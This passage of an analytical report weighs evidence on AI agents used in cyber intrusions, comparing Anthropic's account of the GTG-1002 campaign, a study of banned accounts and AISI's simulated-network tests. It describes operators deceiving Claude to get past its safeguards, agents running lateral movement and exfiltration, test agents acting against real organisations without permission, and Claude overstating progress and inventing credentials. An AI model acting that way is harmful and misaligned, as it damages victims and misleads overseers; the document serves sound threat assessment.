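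AI-linked malware appears to have rarely reached real victims. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI, using a deliberately broad definition that included programs that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. Between December 2024 and June 2025, the team found only 12 of the samples, or 3 percent, on customers' computers. This is a share of known AI-linked samples, so it does not measure what share of all attacks involved AI. The count would also miss an intruder who works through an agent and ordinary tools, as GTG-1002 did.

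### Whether these reports contradict Anthropic's

OpenAI found no new offensive abilities, and Google described most misuse of Gemini as being for productivity. Both findings are compatible with the campaign Anthropic described, because GTG-1002 did not use new techniques either.

The main difference was who carried out the steps of an attack. The people in OpenAI's cases asked for code or text and used it elsewhere, where OpenAI could not see what happened. In its account of the Russian-language malware developer, OpenAI states that its models did not execute the attackers' tools. GTG-1002 connected Claude to its attack tools, and Claude ran them. The simplest explanation is that the companies were describing different parts of the same population of attackers, many of whom used AI as an assistant and a few of whom had built agents to run their intrusions.

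OpenAI's reports are evidence against one of Anthropic's broader claims, that attackers were probably using other leading models the way GTG-1002 used Claude. If the practice had been common by October 2025, OpenAI should have found at least one example, since it had strong reasons to look. But its reports also cover only selected cases, and it may have missed such an operation or kept it private. The evidence suggests that AI-run intrusions were rare in 2025, but it isn't enough to estimate how many there were.

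### The study of 832 banned accounts

The study by Guru and colleagues comes closest to a count. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so the 832 are not a random sample even of the banned accounts. The matching produced 13,873 observations.

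Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 560 of them, or 67 percent, used it to develop malware, and about 65 percent used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network, and lateral movement made up 0.7 percent of all observations. GTG-1002 routinely used Claude for lateral movement, so by this measure its campaign was unusual among the cases Anthropic examined.

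The campaign's use of an agent was not unusual. About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code, which can run commands by itself. Most of their users seem to have used it roughly as programmers do, but to write and fix malicious software. Guru and colleagues found no difference in risk among people who used Claude Code, the ordinary chat window or the API.

The figures count accounts, although the study often calls these accounts actors. One person can hold many accounts. ScopeCreep's developer opened a new ChatGPT account for every conversation, asked for one small improvement and then abandoned the account. If several people did the same with Claude, the 832 accounts belong to fewer than 832 attackers, and the habits of those people are counted more than once.

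All of this describes what people asked Claude to do, which may differ from what they achieved. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. But a novice can ask for help with 16 techniques and fail at most of them. The study also has no comparable figures from before attackers had such models.

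### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the attacker seems, how much Claude contributed to the harm the attacker wanted, and how much damage followed or could have followed. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so a zero in one part makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who develops working malware with Claude gets a substantial score even if no victim is known. The researchers say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

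The average score was 46.8, and the 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4. The researchers call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. This finding may be partly circular, because they also write that techniques such as lateral movement "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If that means using such a technique raises an account's score, accounts that use it will score higher by design.

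The researchers did test for a different kind of circularity. Technical skill is one component of the score, so a high score might simply have identified skilled hackers. But the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, which means that skill explains about 8 percent of the variation in the rest. Removing skill also left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of all 832, so the ranking does not simply reflect skill.

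This test does not address lateral movement. To address it, the researchers would have to remove the points the score gives for impact, then compare the 54 accounts with the others on a measure outside the score, such as the number of victims who confirmed a break-in.

GTG-1002 scored 100 with a fairly ordinary range of techniques, but the score has a similar weakness as evidence. Anthropic already regarded the campaign as exceptional when it devised the scale. A suspected state group had Claude do most of the work and broke into government networks, so the campaign would score highly on all three parts of the scale. The score reflects Anthropic's existing view of the campaign and cannot confirm that view. It does show how far the company placed GTG-1002 from its average case.

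### The rise from 33 to 56 percent

In the study, the share of accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

In the first half there were about 50 accounts rated medium risk or higher for every 100 low-risk ones, and in the second half there were about 128. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce the whole increase.

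That improvement is large but not absurd. The second half begins around September 2025, when Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, and investigators learn what to look for from a discovery like that. An agent that runs commands for hours also leaves a more detailed record than a few questions in a chat window, and the study included only accounts with detailed records.

The researchers' main evidence that attackers really changed their behavior is a shift in techniques. The use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9 percent and automated exfiltration by 6.2 percent, while phishing fell by 8.6 percent and tool development by 12 percent. All four changes suggest that attackers were doing more work inside networks, but the changes are fairly small, and better detection of intrusions in progress would produce the same pattern. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves,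 and the researchers say the most common techniques hardly changed.

The share of riskier accounts rose by more than 20 percentage points, which is odd given how little the techniques changed. One possible reason is that Claude improved during the year. A better model gives attackers more help with the same request, which would raise the score even if their habits stayed the same. That would be a real increase in danger, but not evidence that attackers had adopted GTG-1002's methods. Some of the rise is probably real, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

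Future comparisons will be even harder because Anthropic has used the study to update its detection systems, which now look for the behaviour of the highest-scoring accounts. Anthropic should therefore find more of these accounts whether or not their number is growing.

### The spread that Anthropic reported in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that GTG-1002's way of operating had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its examples include a state espionage group, criminals and a lone individual.

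The clearest criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, from over 40 companies. According to Anthropic, "AI agents performed nearly all of the work". Operators in this collective often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it explore a system they did not fully understand.

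A Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one working method with small changes for each target. The criminal tried to get access to an unreleased version of Claude but never succeeded. GTG-1002 also had about 30 targets, but in 2025 Anthropic presented a campaign of that size as the work of a well-resourced state group.

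These cases are good evidence that criminals and individuals can now run such operations, but not of how many do. Anthropic needs only one example from each class of attacker to say that a method has reached every class. Its statement that AI executed or orchestrated a majority of the operations covers only those it chose to describe. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse", and the study of 832 accounts supports the warning, since over 90 percent of those accounts did not use Claude for lateral movement.

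Press coverage made the evidence sound more general than it was. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* quoted the warning but opened by stating that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Help Net Security's headline, *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks*, described successful attacks, although the study of banned accounts it covered did not measure whether attacks succeeded.

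Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" is also weaker than the claim about scale. One of its examples is a Chinese-speaking espionage group whose workflow produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. Two of the group's members were undergraduates, but they were hardly unskilled, since they were studying computer and communication engineering and one had been an intern at a security company.

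### What security firms saw in 2026

Microsoft's account of the Russian campaign supports one of Anthropic's 2026 cases from the victims' side. Security firms commenting on attacks in general were more restrained. Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, said in 2026 that AI-assisted attacks did not yet require organisations to redesign their defences, though he saw early signs that attackers were adopting AI. He also thought demand for stories about AI's impact was driving some of the hype.

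In *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) summarised the views of two researchers at the security firm Expel, including Marcus Hutchins, who had mocked the MIT paper on ransomware. They said that AI-written malware is real but detectable, and that making it effective still takes expertise. Their view fits the weak programs in Google's survey better than it fits Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attackers are no longer necessary.

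The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Expel's researchers were talking about malware. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials, and an agent that logs in with a real password may not need malware that a scanner could detect. Security firms can investigate such an intrusion without learning that an agent carried it out, since the victim's records list the commands but not who chose them. The firms' cautious assessments are therefore good evidence that AI had not transformed most of the attacks they handled by 2026, but weaker evidence about how many involved an agent.

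Security firms and AI developers could together produce a better estimate of the share of intrusions that involve AI, which a collection of notable cases cannot provide. Security firms could draw a random sample from the intrusions they had investigated and give AI developers the attackers' server addresses and the times of the attacks. The developers could then search their records for matching activity. They would miss attackers who used downloaded models or hid their connections well, so the result would be a minimum.

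## How real intrusions compare with laboratory tests as evidence

A single well-documented intrusion can show that AI agents are able to break into organisations, though it is a poor guide to how often they do. A laboratory test can show this too. Researchers build an imitation network, give a model access and record how far it gets, without anyone losing data or having to wait for a crime. This raises the question of what a report like Anthropic's adds to such tests.

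### The argument from realism

The usual argument for giving real intrusions more weight than laboratory tests is that the intrusions involve real targets and defenders. Skeptics discount tests because the setting is artificial, so a real intrusion should count as evidence even for people whom no test would persuade.

The first premise is fair to the skeptics, because the testers admit the same weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds imitation company networks for models to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that these networks are easier targets than real ones. They have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

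But an artificial setting can also make a test too hard. In its shorter tests, AISI limits how much text a model can process and puts only simple software around it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that these tests therefore understate what models can do. GTG-1002 had a purpose-built framework, and its operators could step in when Claude went wrong. Dismissing a test as artificial therefore requires some reason to think the model would do worse in a real intrusion.

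Breaking into a neglected server would be a real intrusion but a smaller achievement than passing some laboratory tests. GTG-1002 attacked real organisations, but Anthropic has not said whether anyone was monitoring their networks. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AISI's newest imitation network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

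The conclusion also holds only for readers who object to laboratory tests solely because they are artificial. A skeptic who distrusts Anthropic has seen only its description of an intrusion, which could be inaccurate even if the intrusion had real victims.

### The claim that capability doubled in six months

Anthropic presented its tests and the campaign as supporting the same conclusion. In its November post, it repeated its recent argument that cybersecurity had reached an inflection point, and cited "systematic evaluations showing cyber capabilities doubling in six months". The figure apparently comes from Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), published six weeks earlier. It refers to scores on Cybench, a set of hacking-contest puzzles in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text. With ten attempts at each puzzle, Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025,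 solved 35.9 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that autumn, solved 76.5 percent.

The doubling comes from comparing two models on 37 puzzles, of which one solved about 13 and the other about 28. Growth can't continue at that rate, because a success rate of 76.5 percent cannot double. The result also doesn't show that Claude became twice as useful to a hacker, since that depends on how much of the hacker's work resembles the puzzles.

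AISI measures a different doubling, which could continue for longer. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes under AISI's limit on text. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two later models exceeded both trends, but by then the test had few tasks that were hard enough. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and one of the two models solved all six every time.

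The results also depend on how many attempts and how much spending the tester allows. In its October post, Anthropic reports results on a second benchmark, CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9 percent of the programs with a limit of $2 for each flaw, and on 66.7 percent with 30 attempts, which cost about $45. An attacker who wants something valuable will readily spend that much. Anthropic also warns in the post that real problems are more complex and difficult than its evaluations.

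In a further test, Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.5 on nine simulated networks. On one of them, the model succeeded in two of five attempts with only a basic command line. It recognised the known flaw behind the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax and reproduced an existing exploit. On five of the nine networks, it made no meaningful progress without a specialised toolkit. This need for a toolkit is consistent with Klein's remark that the framework was the hardest part of GTG-1002's system, and it is more informative about the November campaign than the doubling is.

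### AISI's simulated networks

In The Last Ones, AISI's best-known imitation network, a model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. These include reconnaissance, stealing credentials, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI groups the steps into nine milestones and scores a model by how many it reaches. AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete all the steps.

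Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial equipment, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

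With only ten attempts, a difference as large as that between three and six successes would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons, even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

AISI concluded from the first result that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once given access to the network, but wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI noted that its test networks still lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. Its tests also began with access already gained, whereas GTG-1002 had to get in from outside.

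AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder network called Zero Energy. AISI had not built an attack route into it, and the NCSC helped review its security. Each machine ran endpoint protection, software that blocks suspicious programs. AISI gave the models nothing but the goal of taking administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

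Zero Energy addresses the complaint that testers leave a path for the model to find, but the test still differed from a real intrusion in other ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects credentials, and that no security team was responding to alarms. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models direct access to internal services that they should have had to work to reach. Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

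The missing security team matters a good deal because evasion seems to have improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 percent for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85, but only 52 percent for evasion, up from 51. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result for the same model, although the two testers may mean different things by "hardened", and the faulty router helped the models on AISI's network.

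### What a test can do that an intrusion cannot

The public knows about the intrusion only through Anthropic's report, so skeptics have only a second-hand account of the realism that was supposed to persuade them. Readers of AISI's results also depend on a report, but another tester can build a similar network and try the same models, while nobody can repeat GTG-1002's campaign against the same 30 organisations.

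Repeated testing has already helped to settle one dispute about test results. After the release of GPT-5.5, people disagreed about whether it was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people were citing results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that scores on several benchmarks were too close to the maximum to show much difference. Newer and harder benchmarks then revealed a large gap. No comparable second measurement exists for the November campaign.

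A tester can also change one thing and keep the rest the same. AISI gave three models the same network and goal, so the difference between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly came from the models. GTG-1002's campaign had no such comparison, so Ars Technica's question about traditional methods remains unanswered. AISI's tests do not answer it either, because AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Nobody can rerun the September 2025 campaign to make that comparison, but AISI could include it in a later test.

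Laboratory tests also give a fuller count of failures. A result of "three of ten" includes the seven attempts that failed. Anthropic gave a rough number of targets but not the number of attempts on each, and it cannot know how many other groups tried something similar elsewhere and gave up. If an agent gets into only one target in 200 and attackers try it on 1,000, about five attacks will succeed, and a report on those five could read much like a report on an agent that succeeds half the time.

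The GTG-1002 intrusions also make it hard to separate Claude's skill from that of its human operators. No model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones until April 2026, yet GTG-1002 had used Claude to break into real organisations seven months earlier. The operators and their framework may have supplied what the model lacked. The real networks may have been easier to breach than the simulated one, or having 30 targets may have given the group more chances to succeed. Anthropic may also have overstated Claude's part. A tester could examine these explanations one at a time by adding a human operator or weakening the simulated network.

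Real intrusions have an advantage over laboratory tests for estimating harm, because they show what attackers do with people, models and software combined. A test of a model on its own leaves out much of what makes it dangerous.

| | Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 | AISI's tests on simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Real organisations, with unknown defences | Imitation networks without a security team |
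| Repeatability | None | Several attempts per model on the same network |
| Raw records | Anthropic has the logs of Claude's side, and the victims have theirs | AISI can record every attempt from start to finish |
| Independence | The company that sells the model | A government body that needs developers to give it access |
| Timeliness | Two months after detection | Sometimes before a model's release |

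AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, whereas a threat report can only follow an attack. But tests can also lag behind attackers, because testers have to guess what attackers will try and then build a test for it. GTG-1002 combined a model, a framework and human approvals in a working operation while most published tests still measured a model alone.

AISI's clearest advantage is its independence. Anthropic's benchmark results and its threat report support each other, but the same company produced both, so a reader who distrusts one has reason to distrust the other.

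Some evidence falls between real intrusions and laboratory tests. Over two weeks, AISI had several models search a staging version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and it found and fixed several real ones. The experiment by Lin and colleagues went further by using agents on a live university network. In such authorised tests, researchers use real systems, keep full records and count failures. These tests would probably be the best answer to a skeptic who objects only to artificial settings, if the organisation's security team responded as it would to a real attack.

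### How one report can move two readers differently

Two careful readers can take the same report and come away with very different beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a belief, shows how:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One hypothesis is that by September 2025 an AI agent could do most of the work of breaking into a real organisation. Suppose two readers both gave it a probability of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7 (about 0.43), before Anthropic's report. All the numbers here are invented.

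The trusting reader thinks Anthropic was 12 times as likely to publish such a report if the hypothesis was true as if it was false, so the odds rise to 5.1, a probability of 0.84. The distrustful reader thinks the report was only 1.5 times as likely, so the odds rise to 0.64, a probability of 0.39.

These ratios can come from different opinions of the source. In a simple model, a reliable company always publishes the report if the hypothesis is true and never if it is false, while an unreliable company has a 50 percent chance of publishing it either way. A reader who is 85 percent sure that Anthropic is reliable would then use a ratio of about 12, and one who is only 20 percent sure would use 1.5. The report also lowers the second reader's trust in Anthropic, from 20 to 13 percent, because an unreliable company is more likely than a reliable one to announce something that the reader thinks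 improbable.

Now suppose that forensic investigators confirm the account, and that both readers give their finding a ratio of 25.

| | Trusting reader | Distrustful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After the report | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| After independent confirmation (ratio 25) | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| After partly independent confirmation (ratio 3) | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| After a repetition of the report (ratio 1) | 0.84 | 0.39 |

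The readers' probabilities end up close together only if the investigators' finding is independent of Anthropic's report, meaning that the report doesn't make the finding any more or less likely, whether we assume the hypothesis is true or false. If the investigators relied on Anthropic's summary, multiplying the two ratios is a mistake. If they merely repeated it, the ratio for their finding should be 1, and a distrustful reader who used 25 would arrive at a probability of 0.94 when the evidence justified 0.39.

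Fully independent evidence for this hypothesis may be hard to find, because a victim's records can confirm a break-in but not Claude's part in it. An outsider who read Anthropic's logs could reassure readers who suspect exaggeration, but not those who suspect the company altered the logs.

Both readers in the example became more confident, but the gap between them grew. Researchers often use "polarisation" for something stronger. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) quotes a definition by Jern and colleagues in which the person with the stronger belief becomes more confident and the person with the weaker belief becomes less so. This could happen here if the less confident reader thought an account without technical traces was more likely to come from a company with a weak story. With a ratio of 0.8, that reader would fall from 0.30 to 0.26 while the trusting reader rose to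 0.84.

Distrust can also keep a disagreement going. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) reports that simulated groups whose members shared evidence always reached consensus when everyone treated all evidence alike. Lasting disagreement became possible when members treated evidence from others as uncertain and trusted it according to how much they agreed with its source about other matters. A security professional who disagrees with Anthropic about regulation might likewise discount its evidence about hackers, and a second report from the company would then do little to persuade them.

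### What an intrusion is evidence for

The hypothesis in the example is only about what a model can do. An intrusion may also seem to support the claims that AI raises the total harm from hacking and that larger dangers from AI are near. It is weaker evidence for the first of these claims than for the hypothesis, and weaker still for the second.

Ars Technica wrote in November 2025 that automating a complex chain of tasks with so little human involvement "remains elusive". GTG-1002's campaign is strong evidence against that view if Anthropic described it accurately. By the end of 2026, several models had completed long chains of steps alone in AISI's tests, which was enough to reach the same conclusion about current models without Anthropic's report. Those tests do not establish what Claude did in September 2025.

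Total harm is harder to infer, because attackers may use AI for break-ins they would have carried out anyway, and defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own flaws. An intrusion does have one advantage over a test here, because the attacker has to overcome real-world obstacles. AISI's researchers, whom Mathur quotes, point out that an attacker has to get past a model's safeguards and monitoring, obtain initial access, and avoid or outpace the defenders. GTG-1002 reportedly did all of this in a handful of cases, although Anthropic's monitoring caught the group within weeks. That shows attackers can overcome these obstacles, but not how many do or how much AI helps those who do.

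The campaign is even less relevant to larger dangers, such as AI systems acting against the wishes of the people in charge of them, because Claude broadly did what its operators asked, although they lied to it about the purpose of the work. A more relevant incident occurred in July 2026, when agents in one of AISI's own tests acted against real people and organisations without permission, as AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two challenges and says the actions were unsuccessful. This record also includes the failures and the uneventful attempts.

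Another invented example shows how quickly the effect fades. Suppose a reader thinks AI is 60 percent likely to raise total harm from hacking if models can do most of the work of an intrusion, and 30 percent likely if they cannot. The reader also thinks larger dangers are 20 percent likely to be near if AI raises that harm, and 15 percent likely if it doesn't. Suppose also that the evidence affects each later hypothesis only through the one before it.

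| Hypothesis | Before any evidence | After the report and independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Models can do most of the work of an intrusion | 30% | 94% |
| AI raises total harm from hacking | 39% | 58% |
| Larger dangers from AI are near | 17% | 18% |

A reader who thinks hacking is more closely connected to other dangers would change their view more on the last line, but support for that connection has to come from evidence other than the intrusion.

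Evidence for the connection could itself divide people. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public evidence that several issues are aligned can move rational readers towards opposite extremes on all of them at once. Suppose one reader gives a 70 percent chance both to the claim about models' hacking ability and to the claim that larger dangers are near, while another gives 30 percent to each, and both treat the claims as unrelated. If they then learn that the claims are either both true or both false, the first reader should go up to 84 percent on each claim and the second down to 16 percent.

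## Whether the reports changed skeptics' minds

An incident has changed a skeptic's mind if the skeptic later states a different view and gives a reason tied to the incident. The same test applies to a group, such as a committee, if its membership stays roughly the same. A politician who calls for regulation after an attack may have already wanted it, and a researcher who starts to worry about AI hacking in 2026 may be reacting to a newer model rather than to GTG-1002. A critic who stops objecting may have lost interest.

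### What the critics doubted in November 2025

Anthropic's critics had different grounds for doubt, and different evidence would be needed to answer each.

| What they doubted | Who doubted it | What could answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | djnn, who found little that anyone could verify | Records from a victim or an outside investigator |
| The autonomy | Tentler, who did not believe attackers could get so much out of the models; Mitrokotsa, who saw a hybrid of human and machine | Logs of the operators' instructions and Claude's commands |
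| The importance | Beaumont, who expected no operational impact; Card, who thought attackers did well enough without AI | Figures for damage with and without AI |
| The motive | LeCun, who alleged a plan to shape regulation; Card, who saw a marketing stunt | Evidence about the company, not the intrusion |

Card could doubt the campaign's importance even if Anthropic's account were entirely correct. The Stack quoted him complaining that most organisations cannot patch the servers they know about or stop people setting bad passwords, and that attackers "still wreck them with bash scripts", which are short command-line programs. An organisation that a simple script can compromise has little more to fear from an AI agent, unless agents greatly increase the number of attacks.

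A consultant who writes as Kostas T complained that Anthropic had spent the whole report showing how its AI could help intruders without giving defenders a single indicator. He summed it up as "90% Flex 10% Value". His criticism was that the report was boastful and unhelpful, not that it was false.

Few of these critics denied that AI can help hackers. The Stack thought it "hardly inconceivable" that attackers would automate their tools this way, and a threat researcher at the security firm Huntress, known as Russian Panda, found it interesting that they were using MCP "to automate the boring stuff". DeepLearning.AI, in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, questioned Anthropic's description of the campaign but wrote that it "stands to reason" that AI can make hacking faster and more effective.

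Readers of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog were similarly divided. Schneier's post, *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), reprinted passages from Anthropic's announcement without comment, so it does not show whether he believed the claims. In the comments, Clive Robinson noted that many people considered the report marketing hype, but he said such an attack was "more than possible".

Skeptics who already accept that AI speeds up attacks have no reason to change their view after reading about another fast attack. To persuade Beaumont or Card, Anthropic would have to show that AI agents break into organisations with sound basic defences, or that they cause much more damage overall.

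### LeCun's reply to Senator Murphy

The best-known objection was about motive. After Anthropic published its findings, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun replied on X, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said these people were using "dubious studies" to frighten everyone so that regulation would end open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Regulatory capture occurs when companies influence regulation enough to make it serve their own interests.

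He did not say in this reply what was wrong with Anthropic's evidence. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that he also reposted an analysis that used an answer from Claude to check Anthropic's report. Claude could presumably judge only whether the text was plausible, since the version ordinary users have cannot access the records of banned accounts.

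LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because his employer, Meta, had released models for anyone to download, though that doesn't make him wrong.

David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, had already accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" on 14 October 2025, a month before the company announced the campaign. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks was responding to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Anyone who agreed with Sacks would have expected Anthropic to publish alarming reports whether or not they were accurate, so the November report gave them little reason to change their minds.

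Anthropic's requests to Congress offer one way to check the accusation. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's printed record of the December hearing, Graham called for three immediate steps: more government testing of models, better sharing of threat information, and more AI tools for defenders. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and favoured "light-touch guardrails" that would require the largest developers to disclose how they test for dangers.

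None of these proposals would ban open models, and disclosure by the largest companies would not drive small developers out of business. LeCun's worry still has some basis. If Congress required testing before release, the rule could burden open models more, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. But "regulated out of existence" greatly overstates what Graham proposed.

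### What the skeptics said later

In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding security flaws for a general release. LeCun wrote on X, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." According to *Yann Le Cun, ancien directeur scientifique en IA chez Meta*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, he was replying to the AI security company Aisle, which had claimed that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had presented.

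He still dismissed the warnings, but his explanation of Anthropic's behaviour had changed somewhat. People seeking regulatory capture need not believe their own warnings, as deluded people do. Aisle's claim is also an odd basis for reassurance, because if cheap models can find the same flaws, Anthropic's model is less special but more attackers can find them.

Two months later, LeCun compared the US government's block on foreigners using two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5, to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). This fits his long-standing support for open access to AI, and he did not say he now found Anthropic's warnings convincing.

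Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, also thought the threat from Mythos Preview was exaggerated. According to the French article, he considered the model only slightly better than its predecessors and thought people had been fooled to some extent. His criticism concerns the size of the improvement, and a model slightly better than one that can already break into networks is still dangerous. His remarks therefore have little bearing on what Claude did in 2025.

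Sacks came closest to changing his position. In April he wrote that the world had no choice but to take the cyber threat from Mythos seriously, but that Anthropic's history of using fear as a strategy was hard to ignore, according to Public Policy's *I dubbi del settore sulle reali capacità del nuovo modello di Anthropic*. His tone was more serious than in October, but this does not show that the reports persuaded him. He was reacting to a new model rather than an intrusion, and his October post had attacked Anthropic's political strategy without denying that AI could help hackers.

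The remarks by Beaumont and Card are first reactions from November 2025. They show what both men thought when the report came out, but not whether it changed their minds.

### The response in Congress

On 26 November 2025, the chairman of the House Committee on Homeland Security and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to request testimony. Their letter (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025) repeats Anthropic's main findings as fact, including the 80 to 90 percent estimate and the claim that this was the first case of its kind. The chairmen also noted that Claude had overstated its progress and invented credentials. Eleven of the letter's 12 footnotes appear to refer to Anthropic's report, and the other cites The Wall Street Journal. The letter shows that the chairmen believed Anthropic's account, but it adds no evidence for it.

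The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's press release uses the phrase "partially autonomous", but the letter to Amodei does not. In the letter, the chairmen wrote that the group had built "an autonomous attack framework" around Claude Code. The body of the press release describes "an autonomous attack against the U.S. company" with minimal human involvement, which also makes it sound as if Anthropic had been the target. The headline's milder wording probably did not reflect a considered judgement about how much the humans had done.

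No member of the subcommittees disputed Anthropic's account at the hearing on 17 December. Some described the campaign as more autonomous than Anthropic's witness, Graham, did. Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the subcommittees, said it showed that complex attacks could now happen with "little to no human interaction". Graham said in a written statement that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator at various decision points".

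Seth Magaziner asked the most critical questions, including why Anthropic took about two weeks to notice the attack. He also thought that a user's request to find weaknesses in their own security should raise an alarm immediately, though that rule would also flag every honest security tester. Both points assume that Anthropic described the attack correctly.

Members mostly used the hearing to support policies they had other reasons to want. Magaziner used the campaign to argue against President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Shri Thanedar criticised the same decision on more general grounds, without mentioning the campaign. He also wanted to renew a law, due to expire at the end of January, that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, used his written statement to criticise staff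 cuts at the government's cybersecurity agency.

Republican members had also taken up related policies before November. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, had called in an October article for closer cooperation between government and companies. Andy Ogles, who chaired the other subcommittee, had two cybersecurity bills before the House, one from April and one from September. At the hearing, Ogles told the witnesses that "we all understood the seriousness of this" but that Anthropic's report had made the country's vulnerabilities clearer.

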